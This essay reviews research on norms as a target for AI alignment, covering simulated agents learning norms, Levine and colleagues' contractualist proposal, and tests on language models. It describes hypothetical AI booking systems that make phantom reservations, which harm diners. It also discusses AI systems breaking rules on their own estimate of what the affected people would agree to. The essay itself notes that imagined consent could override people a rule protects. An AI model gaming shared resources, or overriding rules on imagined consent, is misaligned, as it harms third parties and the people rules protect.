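The agent takes two shortcuts. It assumes that the others already know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what they believe about each other. It also judges each norm separately, because the 68 possible norms in the experiments could form about 300 billion billion combinations.

The third step depends on knowing something about preferences. An untouched apple is evidence of a norm only if the other agent would otherwise have wanted it. That is easy to judge in this world, because every agent likes apples and dislikes effort, but it can be harder among people. A visitor who sees that nobody sits in the front row of a village hall can't tell whether a rule reserves those seats or whether they are uncomfortable.

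In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had recognised 83% of the norms on average, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. But the learner already had a good model of how its world worked, and its list of 68 candidate norms included all five real ones.

The learner also came to believe in many norms that didn't exist. On average, only 32% of the norms it was sure of were in force. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, with a different limit for how dirty the river could get. Others came from coincidence. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and it sometimes concluded that moving was against the rules then. An agent with this belief might stand still when someone needed to clean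 the river.

The learner made the opposite mistake about a norm that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. After 300 steps it was only 40% sure of this norm. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and didn't always manage it, and the learner probably took these failures as evidence that they had no duty to pay.

When the experienced agents followed all five norms, the group earned more in total and few apple fields dried up. Without the norms, the fields dried up quickly.

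Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms would last when agents died and were replaced by newcomers who knew none of the norms. A ban on eating too many apples lasted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. A newcomer could learn its role's duties only from the one other agent in that role, and agents sometimes gave up on a duty halfway through.

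Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the agents in all these tests a preference for following any norm they believed in. Developers can do the same with their own agents but not with anyone else's. The tests therefore leave open whether norms would last among agents that break them whenever they would benefit.

### Norms as a target for AI

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that each AI system should be aligned with norms that suit its role, which everyone affected should help negotiate. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, often aims to satisfy people's preferences instead. But preferences vary with the situation, change over a lifetime and adapt to what is available, so it isn't clear which of a person's preferences a system should satisfy. Under the paper's proposal, a self-driving car should follow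 the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which might include respecting the user's values and refusing to harm others.

They point out that developers partly do this already. The people who rate answers to train chatbots usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would want it themselves. A rater who hates football can still judge whether a match report is accurate.

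Norms also reduce how much a system has to learn, because a limited set of rules can replace many individual preferences. This reduction applies mainly to people the system doesn't serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn what its own user wants. For example, a driverless taxi needs to know its passenger's destination, but not where everyone else on the road is going.

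An agent that knows the norms must also know which setting it is in. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) write in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that a mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from one that gives technical support. AI systems often see only the text of a request, without knowing who is asking or why, so developers make them bland enough for the strictest setting. Leibo and colleagues recommend giving systems more information about their surroundings and letting communities adjust the norms of the systems they use. They also recommend that systems keep learning from feedback, and that users, companies and regulators share authority over them.

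The paper argues more broadly that people can live together without agreeing on values. It rejects the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually reach the same views. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together if they follow the legislature's procedures. People can also keep a norm going without approving of it. They may obey it out of habit, or because they accept how it was made, benefit from it or fear punishment.

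Leibo and colleagues extend this argument to facts. Some communities trust experiments most, while others trust sacred texts or the word of their elders, so agreement on the facts also depends on norms about what counts as evidence. If this is right, parties may need some shared norms before they can have shared facts, as the two farmers did when they had to agree how to measure rainfall. But the paper still separates disagreements that better information might settle from those that come from incompatible values, so a weaker version of the distinction between facts and preferences still holds.

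Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, propose asking which arrangements can last when people and AI systems keep adapting to one another, instead of asking what people want. In their opening example, three AI booking systems compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes phantom bookings to secure seats for its users, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get a meal. The systems knew that their users wanted a table, but this didn't prevent the failure. A rule requiring a deposit for every booking might have prevented it.

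Trivedi and colleagues also argue that better predictions of other people's behaviour wouldn't be enough. People react to predictions, as when an election forecast changes who turns out to vote, and using AI systems can change what people want. Even a correct prediction doesn't give the people affected a say in the decision. They therefore want developers to design institutions, such as rules for markets and reputation systems, along with the agents that will use them.

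They argue for a research programme but don't test their argument. The restaurant example is hypothetical and, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows only that knowing preferences is not enough. Whoever set the deposit would still need some idea of what a table was worth to people. If the deposit were too low, the phantom bookings would continue, and if it were too high, diners would stay at home.

### Do norms store preferences?

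Norms may spare only their followers from having to learn others' preferences, because somebody had to use that knowledge to make the norm. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats rules as stored results of earlier bargains. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m., a newcomer who turns his music down at ten doesn't need to know when his neighbours go to bed. The rule, like a price, already reflects what people there generally want.

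Some norms contain very little information about people's preferences. Which side of the road to drive on is largely an accident of history, and either side would work, although the rule depends on drivers not wanting to crash. A norm can also come to suit people without anyone studying what they want, if communities drop norms that work badly and copy their neighbours' better ones.

The apple simulations give the objection some support. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started three agents with no norms, the agents came to agree on some by watching each other and trying out possible rules, but many of these norms were pointless. The five norms that kept the apple fields productive came from the researchers, who knew what the agents needed.

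Norms also influence preferences. In a 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues model a person's preferences as partly the product of the approval and disapproval that person has received. Someone who grows up in a town that bans noise after ten at night may come to want quiet at that hour. The ban then partly reflects residents' preferences and also helps shape them.

### Who had a say?

A norm may reflect the preferences of only some of the people who live under it. Leibo and colleagues (2024) cite research which found that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree when asked. They also note that people once considered slavery appropriate.

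An agent that learns norms by watching would learn an unjust norm as easily as a fair one. It sees that people comply, but it can't tell from that alone whether they agree with the norm or are afraid to break it. Asking them what they want might not solve this, because people can adapt their wishes to unfair treatment.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that AI systems should follow norms that are justifiable to each person affected, a standard some existing norms would fail. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy an AI system that writes copyrighted stories. A simple majority vote would allow this, but a fair negotiation might give copyright holders a veto.

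To negotiate such a norm, people have to say what they want, or someone has to speak for them. The parties therefore need to know about each other's preferences when they make or revise the norm, but not every time someone follows it. Negotiation doesn't guarantee fairness, because someone with nowhere else to go may accept a very poor deal that is still better than none.

### When the rules run out

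Even a fair norm can fail to fit a case its makers didn't foresee. Levine and colleagues give the example of a road sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". A doctor driving an ordinary car to an accident should probably be allowed to pass, while an ambulance driver visiting a friend should not, although the sign's wording suggests the opposite. Norms can also conflict. In an example from the 2025 paper by Leibo and colleagues, the norms of a religious baker's community clash with those of the customers when the baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding.

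Levine and colleagues' answer comes from contractualism, the view that people should settle conflicts by terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. They propose that an AI system should follow rules in familiar cases. In unusual cases, or when a mistake would be serious, it should estimate what the people affected would agree to. Real negotiation comes closest to the ideal but takes the most time and effort. Simulating a negotiation is cheaper, and applying a rule is cheaper still. The system should choose the method *m* that maximises

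average of (Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*(*m*)

Here Δ*u* is how much each of the *n* people gains compared with not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The product of the gains is Nash's standard, which favoured the coin toss in the concert game.

Suppose a household robot sees water running from a neighbour's tap into its owner's garden, and the rule is not to touch other people's property. Turning off the tap would be worth 2 to the owner and 8 to the neighbour if he had forgotten it. If he had left it on to fill a pond, turning it off would still be worth 2 to the owner but would make the neighbour 3 worse off. The robot thinks there is a one in five chance that he forgot.

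If the robot turns off the tap without knowing more, the average product is 0.2 × 16 − 0.8 × 6 = −1.6. Following the rule gives 0, so the robot should leave the tap alone. If it could first find out whether the neighbour had forgotten the tap, it would turn it off only in that case, and the average would be 0.2 × 16 = 3.2. Finding out is worthwhile if doing so lowers the average by less than 3.2. The robot could ring his doorbell or, if he is away, work out what he would probably say, but either way it has to learn something about what he wants.

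Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving four language models 240 short cases, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone involved would benefit from breaking the rule.

Models told to apply rules wrote short answers and did well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose between the two methods mostly applied rules in easy cases and more often simulated a negotiation in hard ones, so their accuracy and answer length fell in between. The instruction to choose helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

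The results favour simulated negotiation partly because the researchers decided the correct answers themselves, by asking what the parties would agree to. The experiment therefore shows that models can switch between the two methods, but not that the negotiated answers are morally better. The cases also described who stood to gain or lose, which an agent in the real world would often have to find out.

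Even in a small town, it can be difficult to know when to make an exception to a shared norm. Levine and colleagues imagine a New Year's Eve party in a town that bans noise after ten. The hosts have invited all their neighbours, who have agreed to the noise. An AI system that knew this could recommend an exception to the ban. But it would have to know what every neighbour wanted, including one who had a newborn baby and had agreed only to be polite. If the system only imagined their consent, it could recommend an exception against the wishes of the people the ban protects.

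Exceptions also make norms less useful to strangers. Drivers can rely on a red light because other drivers don't decide at each junction whether to obey it. If drivers began to run red lights whenever they thought everyone would agree, each would have to guess how the others had judged the situation, and would again need to know what the others wanted.
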